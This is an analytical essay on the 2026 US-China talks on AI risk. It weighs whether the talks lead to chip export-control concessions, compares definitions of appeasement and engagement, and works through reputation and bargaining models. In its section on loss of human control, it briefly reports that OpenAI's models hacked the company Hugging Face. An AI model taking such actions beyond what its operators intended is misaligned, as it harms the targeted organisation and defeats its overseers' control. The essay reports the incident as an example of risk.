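# Talks with a rival state on AI risk: whether they lead to concessions, and how engagement differs from appeasement

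## The US-China talks on AI and the dispute about them

In 2026 the United States and China began regular official talks on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the talks in Beijing in May, formally set them up in Washington in September, and returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Supporters say the talks could help the two leading AI powers warn each other of accidents and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and criminals. Critics expect Washington to give up something it should keep in exchange for the meetings, above all its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and some compare the talks with appeasement. The dispute is about whether talking with a rival about AI risk makes a government more likely to make concessions.

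"Sitting down" with a rival can mean a dialogue or a negotiation. In a dialogue, officials exchange views and information without trying to agree on terms. In a negotiation, they try to agree on terms, which may bind one side or both. A concession is something of value that a state gives up, or a measure it forgoes, because the other side wants it. It is unilateral if the other side has not agreed to give anything in return. A telephone line for AI accidents is hard to count as a concession by either government, since both want it and neither gives up much. Suspending a chip rule because Beijing asked would be a concession, and whether it was a bad one would depend on what Washington got in return. Critics of the talks must also argue that the talks lead Washington to give up things it would otherwise have kept.

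### Why two rivals would talk about AI at all

One worry the US and China share is that non-state groups will misuse AI. A model that can find flaws in software, or guide someone through making a pathogen, would also be useful to a criminal gang in a third country. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as the purpose of the talks in May 2026. In a television interview transcribed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he said the two governments would work out best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models.

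Another worry is loss of human control, where an AI system takes actions that its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, as Roytburg noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). If the target had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

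Military accidents raise the same problem with higher stakes. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. The newsletter AI Safety in China included her comments in its survey of Chinese expert opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

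Neither government can deal with these dangers alone. Rules for American laboratories do not apply to Chinese ones, and a warning helps only if the other government receives and believes it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also in the AI Safety in China survey, added that competition makes the problem worse, because both sides may become less secure the harder each seeks security in a technological lead. All these experts published around Trump's visit to Beijing, when Chinese commentators had good reason to sound welcoming, and they do not speak for their government. Even so, the dangers they list overlap heavily with Bessent's.

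Competition also limits what talks can do. After the Beijing summit, Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Agreement is hard because a safety rule that slows only one side helps the other, and neither government can easily see what happens inside the other's laboratories. Cai wrote that China would not passively join review and compliance frameworks that the United States alone defined. Xiao thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow topics instead: technical exchanges on testing, exercises simulating AI emergencies, a shared vocabulary, and a way to communicate about incidents. Four months later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents.

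### The record from 2023 to 2025

The talks of 2026 had a short and interrupted history behind them.

- November 2023, Woodside, California: President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Chinese officials later referred to the "San Francisco" consensus.
- May 2024, Geneva: officials from the two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI. They produced no joint statement and no joint project, and the Chinese side objected to American limits on chip sales.
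- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2024 to September 2026: the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about reviving them and places the real bargaining of these years in chip controls and computing power.
- October 2025, Busan: Trump and Xi reached a trade deal. The fact sheet on it, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), contains no mention of AI.

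The Busan deal did cover export controls. For one year from 10 November 2025, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. China suspended sweeping new controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and much electronic equipment.

The Busan deal counts against the view that AI talks lead to concessions on technology. Washington suspended an export-control rule when the two governments had no AI talks under way, as part of a trade deal in which China also gave something in return. Critics can still point out that Beijing learned American export controls were negotiable, and that the officials who negotiate trade have since taken on AI as well.

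Some on the Chinese side showed interest in new talks before the Beijing summit. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

### Beijing, May 2026

The American and Chinese texts on the Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May differ on whether the leaders agreed anything about AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but does not mention AI. Two days after its release, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments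 on AI. The Chinese government published his statement as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The American side announced the talks orally. Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol. He ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. They did not start that soon. By July officials were planning for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

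The two governments had agreed only to hold a conversation. They announced no agenda, list of participants or date, and neither text contains any commitment on chips or AI safety. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, found few major new deals of any kind. Its analysis, *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), describes strategic competition between the two countries as unchanged.

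The decision about who coordinates the talks may matter more than the thin texts. In Geneva, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. After Beijing, the trade negotiators took over most of the coordination. An analysis from an AI governance centre at Fudan University called this practical, since the trade teams already met often, and predicted that the AI dialogue would now focus more on trade questions, including export controls.

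The new Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive" goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that phrase as excluding advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls. On that reading, the board has no mandate to bargain over chips, but the same people negotiate with each other on both trade and AI.

### Washington, September 2026

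The AI dialogue started when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, a few days before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and the leaders adopted a version of the idea.

This time the American and Chinese texts nearly match. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items in almost the same words. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and reported that the leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The Americans promised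 the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the Chinese promised it "in" November.

The written result is a dialogue by the definitions above, because exchanging views obliges neither government to change its conduct, and the channel obliges them only to set up a means of communication. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents the channel should be used for or what each side would tell the other. The two militaries had still not finished a separate memorandum on crisis communication, but they agreed to conclude it as soon as possible.

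The two presidents sounded further apart in public than in their texts. On the morning of 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi, standing next to him, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control at all times. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests that week. China's list of eight results does not mention chips. Beijing would have had good reason to list a public concession on chips, so the omission is fair evidence that Xi did not get one at the summit. It does not rule out a private understanding or a licence that the US might grant later.

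### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations before the third summit in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

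Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, carried in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control. Trump, according to the same account, named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account records no agreement on AI and does not mention the dialogue session planned for that month in the September texts.

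The largest claim about Shenzhen was again oral. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. AsiaOne carried his remarks in a Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account contains no such pledge. Xi's line about human control is compatible with Bessent's version but is far vaguer and does not mention armed forces. Until both governments put the pledge in writing, it is best treated as one participant's description of a conversation.

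Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Xi still went ahead with the meeting and greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). In this case, Washington did not have to soften its chip policy to get the meeting. But this evidence covers only one week. A fourth summit was still to come in Miami in December, and a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

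### Export controls, the concession critics fear most

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad, or forbid the sale. The American controls at issue cover the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Developers use many thousands of these chips at once to train and run large AI models, so a country that cannot buy enough of them, and cannot yet make equivalents, will train fewer large models and serve fewer users.

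Some of the rules depend on how powerful a chip is. In November 2026 the best chip that Chinese buyers could obtain, and only with a licence, was the American company Nvidia's H200, one tier below its best model. Other rules depend on who the buyer is. Without the suspended rule on affiliates, a blacklisted company may be able to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. The November measures addressed another way around the rules, in which a Chinese firm rents time on a chip in another country instead of importing one.

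These controls are the obvious thing for Washington to give up, because Beijing keeps asking for them to be eased and the administration can do so quickly. Chinese officials objected to the controls in Geneva, and before the Beijing summit Heritage Foundation (2026) listed easier export controls among the things China would probably seek. The administration can loosen them by granting licences or by suspending a rule, as it did at Busan. Doing so is harder to undo than joining a dialogue, because a government cannot recall chips that its companies have delivered.

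The administration also thinks the controls affect safety. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. If he is right, selling better chips in return for a promise about AI risk could increase the risk the United States had set out to reduce. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger might accept a smaller lead in return for a promise that both sides could check.

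It is uncertain how much Beijing would concede in return for looser controls. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200 from Chinese buyers, who were trying to build up their own chip industry, though he thought that industry was many years behind. Because the H200 is a second-tier chip, the lack of orders might mean that Chinese firms no longer want American hardware, or that they are holding out for something better. Bessent also had an interest in making the administration's licensing policy look harmless.

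### Four positions, and no party line

Opponents of the talks doubt that China would keep its word and expect it to use the contact for its own ends. Others support talks but not agreements, so that the two governments can share warnings without binding American companies to rules that Chinese companies might ignore. A third group accepts safety agreements as long as chips are not part of the bargain. A fourth would include chips, because it believes that the United States must offer something in return for a worthwhile safety commitment and that access to chips is what Beijing most wants.

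The administration's statements fit more than one of these positions. Trump's September post is close to supporting talks without a signed agreement. Bessent defended the military understanding as having "nothing to do with competition" and promised in the same interview to keep chip restrictions in place, so he is closer to those who want agreements that exclude chips.

When the news site Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks in May 2026, their views did not divide along party lines. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the talks because he thought the two most powerful countries need some baseline relationship, but he wanted to see the details first. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, backed the administration and wanted the talks to lead to "some kind of international agreement" on the limits of the technology. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut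 Democrat, saw more competition than cooperation, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner, and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

Three senators are too few to measure opinion in Congress, and none of these three was a Republican opponent of the talks. Among them, though, the Democrats were divided and the warmest supporter was a Republican. Blumenthal's objection, that technology could be stolen, also differs from the usual fear about chips. Theft is a loss but not a concession, because nobody in Washington decides to hand the technology over, and it could happen even if the government refused every Chinese request. His worry therefore applies even to a dialogue with no terms to agree, and officials and companies can guard against theft by limiting what they disclose. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had already refused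 to give a Chinese think tank access to its new model, Mythos.

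## What separates engagement from appeasement

Some critics compare the US-China talks on AI with appeasement. Whether the comparison is fair depends heavily on what they mean by the word, because scholars use "appeasement" and "engagement" for some of the same policies. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, for example, the United States offered North Korea heavy fuel oil and nuclear energy, and North Korea agreed to shut down a programme that could have given it nuclear weapons. According to a review by Schmidt, the political scientist Stephen Rock's *Appeasement in International Politics* (2000) counted American policy towards North Korea as successful appeasement. Haass and O'Sullivan's article *Terms of Engagement* (2000) praised the same agreement as engagement. All three also thought that Washington's attempt to win over Saddam Hussein's Iraq before the 1990 invasion of Kuwait had failed,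 but Rock called the policy appeasement while Haass and O'Sullivan called it engagement.

### Three definitions of appeasement

The word "appeasement" comes from the French *apaiser*, and until early in the twentieth century it could describe constructive kinds of concession, according to Bottom's *Appeasement*. In 1920 Winston Churchill told Prime Minister David Lloyd George that he would accept a peace with the Soviets to "appease the general situation". Neville Chamberlain's concessions to Adolf Hitler at Munich in 1938 discredited the word. Cortright, another reviewer of Rock's book, called it "almost an epithet".

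Scholars who went on using it defined it in quite different ways. Daniel Treisman, in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), set his own definition beside two others:

- Paul Kennedy, a historian: settling quarrels "by admitting and satisfying grievances through rational negotiation and compromise".
- Rock: reducing tensions with an adversary by removing the causes of conflict and disagreement.
- Treisman: making unilateral concessions to a challenger, or a potential one, in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict.

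Under Kennedy's definition, much ordinary diplomacy is appeasement. Washington and Beijing appeased each other in this sense at Busan in October 2025, and neither had reason to be ashamed of it. Washington suspended an export rule that Beijing resented, and Beijing suspended its new controls on rare earths.

Rock's definition is wider still. As Treisman points out, it does not require the appeaser to concede anything, and it makes "appeasement" nearly a synonym for conciliation or even negotiation. The channel for AI incidents that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 would qualify, since it could stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Rock's strategies even include reciprocal deals and mixtures of rewards and threats, according to Pen and Sword's description of his book. Calling the talks appeasement in Kennedy's or Rock's sense is therefore not in itself an objection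 to them.

Appeasement in Treisman's sense is a more serious accusation. It means that a government gives something up, with no agreed return, in the hope of avoiding a conflict. A government can do this without holding any talks, for example by quietly dropping a planned rule before the rival has complained. Treisman calls the deliberate lowering of demands on more aggressive opponents "anticipatory appeasement". Officials can also hold monthly talks for years without appeasing anyone.

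Whether a concession is appeasement also depends on the motive. If Washington let a company sell chips to China purely for the company's revenue, the sale might be unwise, but it would not be appeasement. Treisman also doesn't think appeasement is always foolish. In his model, a state with limited resources and several challengers can do better by yielding to one of them. His definition is still the most useful for judging AI talks, because critics of the talks mainly worry about making concessions and getting nothing in return.

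### How politicians use the word

Public debate rarely follows any of these definitions. *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations* (DiMuccio, 1998) reviewed the scholarship and found that most journalists, politicians and pundits, and many prominent students of international relations, had virtually ignored it. They relied on the highly negative view of appeasement left by the 1930s. The paper named China, Bosnia and North Korea as cases subject to "journalistic dogma". According to a book from the Tobin Project, Americans so often see negotiating with an adversary as appeasement and weakness that many policymakers are reluctant to recommend it in public.

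*The Debate over North Korea* (Cha and Kang, 2004) collects criticisms of American policy from the fight over the Agreed Framework. Congressmen Benjamin Gilman and Christopher Cox called the policy "a cycle of extortion". Senator John McCain accused President Bill Clinton of becoming a "co-conspirator" with North Korea's leader. Representative Dana Rohrabacher complained that Washington was giving the North Koreans everything they wanted.

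If these politicians meant appeasement in Treisman's sense, they were wrong, because the Agreed Framework required something of North Korea in return. A better version of their complaint is that a promise the other side breaks may be worth no more than no promise at all. North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in 1994, but in October 2002 its officials told an American delegation that they were pursuing a second, secret nuclear weapons programme, which used enriched uranium. Washington had got less from the deal than it expected. That is a reason to demand better checks, and it makes Rock's verdict of success look premature, but it does not show that Washington made concessions without getting anything in return.

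### Engagement as contact, and engagement as incentives

The word "engagement" is no better defined. RealClearWorld's *Defining Engagement in the Middle East* (2009) criticized both sides of the American argument over talking to adversaries in the Middle East for discussing the effects of engagement without defining the word.

Some people use "engagement" to mean little more than contact. Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator, said in a speech quoted by The American Conservative that engagement "isn't appeasement or surrender or even negotiation". He saw it as a way to build bridges and understand others better. Chester Crocker, who ran African affairs at the State Department from 1981 to 1989, had a more ambitious view. In an article reposted by Almendron, he argued that talks are just a first step towards changing how the other government sees its interests and options. He too denied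 that this was appeasement. The greatest risk he saw was that engagement might succeed, because Washington would then have to decide whether to reciprocate with steps of its own. On his account, successful talks do lead to pressure for concessions, but in response to a move by the other side.

Haass and O'Sullivan define engagement as a strategy that depends to a significant degree on positive incentives, such as export credits, access to technology, diplomatic recognition or a summit. Engagement is conditional when the two governments negotiate a series of exchanges, and unconditional when one government changes its policy without explicitly expecting anything in return.

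Unconditional engagement sounds much like Treisman's unilateral concession, but Haass and O'Sullivan think it suits a country's civil society and private businesses. They favour cultural exchanges and similar offers because these are the least likely to prop up a dubious regime. They generally reserve conditional engagement for governments. Letting China have advanced chips in the hope of goodwill from Beijing would go against their advice.

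In *Defining Engagement* (2001), Evan Resnick defined engagement as an attempt to influence a state's political behaviour by building up contacts with it in many areas at once, including diplomacy, trade, military affairs and culture. He limited "appeasement" to ceding territory or a sphere of influence. This distinction is clear but fits AI poorly, because his definition of appeasement would not cover a state that handed over its best technology without getting anything in return.

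People can also call the same policy either engagement or appeasement. DebateUS's *Defining "Economic Engagement"* quotes the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, who listed several terms for building trade ties to influence another state, including economic engagement, inducement and "carrots". He added that critics call it economic appeasement.

In American policy on China, people associate "engagement" with past disappointments. The Carnegie Endowment (1997) published a complaint that the Clinton administration had embraced China in the hope of better behaviour and gained nothing. MacroPolo (2019) reviewed the administration's speeches and strategy documents and found that the policy balanced several objectives, although many people now remember it as an explicit attempt to transform China's political system. The AI dialogue of 2026 is far more modest than that policy was by either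 account. Its officials are supposed to exchange views on risks, and China's failure to become more democratic is weak evidence about whether they can do that usefully.

### Engagement for hawks

In *Hawk Engagement and Preventive Defense on the Korean Peninsula* (2002), Victor Cha of Georgetown University defended engagement while sharing many of the critics' suspicions. He agreed with sceptics in the George W. Bush administration that years of incentives had not changed North Korea's intentions, but disagreed that Pyongyang took engagement as a sign of weakness.

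*N. Korea Needs Something to Lose* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) argues that hawks have their own reasons to support talks. Allies and neighbours would support punishing North Korea only after they had seen friendlier efforts fail. Threats would also work better once the country had begun to enjoy some benefits: "Today's carrots are tomorrow's most effective sticks." Meanwhile, the United States could keep building missile defences, which would show that it was talking from strength.

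South Korea had already imposed a penalty of this kind in June 1999. When the North detained a South Korean tourist on spy charges, Seoul suspended the tours that were earning the North hard currency, and the North released the tourist.

Cha's argument about sticks applies only to ongoing benefits. Seoul could stop the tours overnight, whereas a chip keeps working after the seller and buyer fall out. Washington could threaten to stop future deliveries, but the threat would be weak if Chinese firms no longer wanted American chips, which is one explanation for the few H200 orders that Bessent reported.

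### Four questions to ask of any step

These definitions suggest four questions for judging a step in AI diplomacy.

1. Does the government give anything up? If it does not, it cannot be appeasing anyone in Treisman's sense.
2. Does it get an agreed return? This is the line that Haass and O'Sullivan draw between conditional and unconditional engagement. A return that nobody can check should count for less.
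3. Can it take the gift back? Haass and O'Sullivan warn that one-off transfers can feed a cycle of demands, as the other side tries to raise the price of each change in its conduct. They prefer benefits that last only as long as the relationship does, or aid in instalments, such as the regular deliveries of fuel oil to North Korea.
4. Does the gift make the rival stronger in the next dispute? Almost any economic benefit does so a little, since it frees money for other purposes. Advanced chips would do so more directly.

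Whether a step can be appeasement depends on what the government gives up and what it gets. The questions about taking the gift back and strengthening the rival are there to gauge how much harm a mistake would do. Even a fair exchange can be risky in these ways, for instance if a government trades something it can never recover for a promise that the other side later breaks. The list leaves out motive, although Treisman's definition includes it, because officials seldom admit that they are yielding to avoid a conflict, and a gift of chips would have much the same effect on China's abilities whatever the reason for it.

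Here is how seven possible steps come out from the American side.

| Step | What the US gives up | Return from China | Can the US take it back? | Does it strengthen China in the next dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Almost nothing | The same line | Yes | No |
| Notice of incidents | Some secrecy about failures | The same kind of notice | It can stop sending notices but not recall old ones | Slightly, if a notice reveals a weakness |
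| Exchange of testing methods | Some know-how | Chinese methods | No | Possibly, depending on the methods |
| Joint statement on human control | Little, if it is already American policy | The same statement | Yes, at some cost to its reputation | Only if the US alone acts on it |
| Mutual limit with checks | Freedom to build or use some systems | The same limit | Yes, but not the lost time | Only if China cheats unseen, or the limit costs the US more |
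| One-sided chip sale | Part of its lead in computing power | None agreed | Future sales only | Yes |
| Chips sold for checked limits | Part of its lead in computing power | Limits that the US can check | Future sales only | Yes, unless the limits outweigh the chips |

Of these, only the one-sided chip sale is appeasement in Treisman's sense, and then only if Washington allows it in the hope of avoiding trouble with Beijing. A mutual limit would require the United States to give up far more than a crisis line would, but China would give up the same freedom.

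Selling China chips in return for verified limits would be a trade, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a good one. The United States could lower the risk by releasing the chips in batches, each after inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the limits. Haass and O'Sullivan warn that any such schedule loses most of its point if the other side finds it can reach the next stage without meeting the earlier conditions.

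### Two hard cases: shared tests and summits

Exchanging testing methods, which Bessent named as a goal before the Shenzhen summit, could help a rival build more dangerous models, even though it looks like harmless technical cooperation. To find out whether a model can break into a bank's network, testers need realistic break-in tasks, a way of scoring the results, and techniques for getting the model to perform at its best. A developer could use much of the same material to train a better hacking model. The side that knows less gains more from the exchange, and the other side can't take back what it has shared.

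Officials could reduce the danger by sharing their test procedures but keeping the test material secret. Each government could explain which dangers it tests for, at what stage, who runs the tests and what result would delay a release. However, neither could then rerun the other's tests. Handing over know-how in this way would be a concession, unlike the theft that Senator Blumenthal fears.

A meeting can also give a rival state something it wants. Haass and O'Sullivan include scheduling summits among the incentives a government can offer. They write that summits during détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the 1970s, gave the Soviet Union political status it very much wanted. Crocker warns that a hostile regime may claim legitimacy from engagement, whatever Washington says publicly.

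How much status a state gains from a meeting depends on how much it already has. An isolated state like North Korea gains considerably from a handshake with an American president. China has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and diplomatic relations with most of the world, so a session between AI officials adds little to its standing. Bessent's phrase "two A.I. superpowers" may add more. China can also confer status on the United States, as when Xi went to the airport in Shenzhen to greet Trump.

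A government can't take back the publicity a meeting gave its rival, even if it cancels the next one. For the US and China, this is usually a small concession that each side makes to the other. The concession becomes large if one side also gives up something else to keep the talks going, for example by postponing a chip rule to keep a summit on schedule.

### Can engagement slide into appeasement?

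Critics of the talks reasonably reply that governments seldom decide outright to give away an advantage. They agree to a meeting, which gives up almost nothing. Then they hold back a new rule to avoid spoiling the meeting, and later they accept a vaguer promise than they wanted because the officials running the talks need a result. Each step looks harmless or at least fair, but together they amount to a one-sided concession. Someone who applies the four questions to each step separately could miss this.

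Haass and O'Sullivan favour engagement, but they provide some of the best evidence for this worry. When the United States was engaging Iraq between 1988 and 1990, it guaranteed credits for Iraqi purchases of American farm goods, which gave American farming and industrial interests a reason to want the policy to continue. Because Washington had set no clear conditions, officials had few benchmarks for judging Saddam Hussein's conduct and tended to interpret it in ways that justified the existing policy.

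Europe's "critical dialogue" with Iran in the 1990s went wrong for a related reason. European countries wanted Iran's energy and access to its market, so Iran was confident they would not break off relations, which left them with little influence over it. Haass and O'Sullivan conclude that engagement works only when leaving is a credible option.

A Middle East Quarterly reviewer of a book on engagement thought its editors had not listened to their own contributors. One contributor, Kenneth Juster, saw risks in "even limited engagement with a problem state". He wanted such a state to show willingness to improve its conduct before anyone engaged with it.

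In both cases, though, money was part of the relationship from early on, through credit guarantees for Iraq and European trade with Iran. The two cases show how commercial ties can make it hard for a government to abandon a policy, but they are much weaker evidence about talks in which officials only exchange views. American chip companies would have reason to lobby for sales to China with or without an AI dialogue. Haass and O'Sullivan also found that the failed engagement with Iraq had a benefit, one that Cha later promised to hawks. Because Washington had visibly tried cooperation, Iraq's Arab neighbours could not excuse the invasion of Kuwait as a response to American pressure, which made it easier for the United States to build a coalition.

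Cha's views have since changed a lot. After North Korea's admission in October 2002, he would support engagement only if the North returned to the earlier status quo. By 2026 he was arguing that Washington could no longer treat complete denuclearisation as a prerequisite for engagement (Park, 2026). According to Blue Roof Politics' *Victor Cha, a North Korea Dove*, he also wanted Washington to reduce the number of American troops in South Korea and encourage Seoul to tone down its deterrence strategy. A critic could fairly call this a slide towards appeasement. But Cha's stated reason was that three decades of trying to denuclearise North Korea had failed, and those efforts had included heavy sanctions as well as talks. That failure probably did more to change his mind than any habit of talking.

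A government that wants to avoid sliding into appeasement can write down its conditions at the start and review all its steps as a whole, for example once a year. Haass and O'Sullivan add that rewards should relate closely to the issue under discussion, so that a setback in one area does less damage in others. In AI talks, that would mean trading safety information for safety information and leaving chips out of the exchange.

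Evidence on how often governments slide from engagement into appeasement includes research on whether one concession invites the next, the history of Munich, and the record of what other governments have conceded to start talks and keep them going. For the United States and China, the most direct evidence is whether Washington has loosened or delayed its chip controls to protect a meeting.

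## When one concession leads to the next

The fear that one concession leads to another is centuries older than the dispute about AI. Machiavelli warned that a ruler who yields to a threat to avoid war usually fails to avoid it, because those he yielded to "will seek to extort further concessions". Treisman, who quotes the passage, found the same idea in Thucydides.

Game theorists have since worked out two ways this could happen. A state that yields may show its rivals that it is weak, so they ask for more. Or it may give up something that makes a rival stronger, so the rival can insist on more. The difference matters for AI policy because almost any visible concession, however trivial, is risky if the danger is looking weak. If the danger is strengthening the rival, a government can safely concede a good deal as long as it keeps whatever confers power.

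### What yielding reveals

The theory of reputation grew out of a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in, say, 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which would leave both worse off than sharing. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

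Selten showed that this cannot work if everyone knows the chain's profits and reasons correctly. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market, and the competitor will open. In the town before that, a price war cannot change what happens in the last one, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1981) pointed out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a chain that had fought every competitor so far would not frighten the next, who would still be certain that the chain would give in.

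Real competitors are never that certain. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) lets them suspect that this chain is one of the few that gain from a price war. In the paper's example, competitors start out thinking there is a one in ten chance of this, and each would gain as much from a shared market as it would lose in a price war. An ordinary chain now has a reason to fight early on, because fighting keeps competitors unsure which kind of chain it is. Competitors foresee this and mostly stay away. With 20 towns, none opens in the first 17, and competitors are willing to risk it only in the last three. But if the chain ever shares a market, later competitors take that as proof that it is ordinary, and all of them open.

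Milgrom and Roberts found the same pattern under a different assumption, that rivals slightly suspect the chain of following a fixed habit of fighting or sharing the market. They also found that a reputation is worth more when the chain expects more encounters and cares more about future profits.

This is the critics' argument in its purest form, with Washington in place of the chain and Chinese requests in place of the competitors. Kreps and Wilson listed international diplomacy among the possible uses of their theory. Their main result also holds for a single competitor that keeps coming back, which is closer to Beijing's position than a series of different competitors is.

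There are good reasons not to apply Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model directly to concessions between states. Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that they had set up the model to favor their result, since the chain loses its reputation the first time it yields to a competitor, which makes that reputation more valuable. They also found that small changes in their assumptions about what the players know could greatly change the outcome.

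Their second model is more worrying for anyone who wants Washington never to yield. In it, the chain faces one persistent competitor, and each is unsure how tough the other is. Both may keep fighting in the hope that the other will quit first, even when both are almost sure to lose money in the meantime. China also has a reputation to defend, so if both governments refused ever to give way, the likely result would be a long and expensive standoff.

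The historical evidence for the theory is also thin. According to Treisman, scholars have found only "sketchy evidence" that other states judge a state irresolute after it fails to fight a challenge. All the great powers have backed out of confrontations or made secret concessions, and their reputations have suffered less than the standard models suggest.

Another difference is that the chain gets nothing when it yields, whereas at Busan Washington got relief from China's rare-earth controls. Even a very tough government might have made that trade, so it is little evidence that Washington was weak. But Beijing may have learned that restricting rare earths is a good way to get an American export rule suspended.

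### What yielding hands over

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) leaves out reputation. In his model, the two sides know everything about each other, so yielding reveals nothing. They divide territory, and the territory each side holds affects how well it would do in a war. In each round, the rival announces a new division, and the defender either accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight keeps all the territory permanently.

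The model needs four quantities:

- x is the rival's share of the prize, from 0 to 1. The defender has the rest, 1 − x.
- p(x) is the rival's chance of winning a fight when it holds x.
- c is what a fight costs the defender.
- d is the weight the defender puts on the next round compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a gain next round counts for nine-tenths of the same gain now.

The whole prize is worth 1 per round, so owning it forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, or 1/(1 − d) with d = 0.9.

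The rival wants as much as it can get without a fight. It therefore picks the new share that leaves the defender exactly indifferent between fighting and giving way:

(1 − p(old x)) / (1 − d) − c = (1 − new x) + d × [(1 − p(new x)) / (1 − d) − c]

The left side is the value of fighting now, at odds that depend on what the rival already holds. The right side is the value of giving way. The defender keeps a smaller share this round and can still fight in the next, but at worse odds because it conceded.

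Suppose that d is 0.9, c is 2 and the rival starts with half the prize. Suppose too that the defender is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes, and that p(x) = x, so a side's chance of winning equals its share. If the defender fights now, it has a half chance of something worth 10, but it also loses 2 by fighting, so fighting is worth 5 − 2 = 3.

If the rival asks for 0.52, the defender keeps 0.48 this round. Fighting next round would be worth 4.8 − 2 = 2.8, or 2.52 today. Conceding is therefore worth 0.48 + 2.52 = 3, the same as fighting now, so the defender concedes. If the rival had asked for 0.6, conceding would have been worth only 2.2, and the defender would have fought.

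The next round begins at 0.52, and the same thing happens again. With p(x) = x, the condition simplifies to new x = old x + c(1 − d)², so the rival gains 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 every round, and after 25 rounds the defender has nothing. The defender could lose everything sooner. After round 15 the rival holds 0.8, and the defender's one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 10 only just covers the cost of fighting, so the defender has no reason to resist a demand for everything that is left.

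The defender in this example never makes a mistake, because each concession is too small to be worth a fight. Fearon calls this pattern "salami tactics", Thomas Schelling's phrase.

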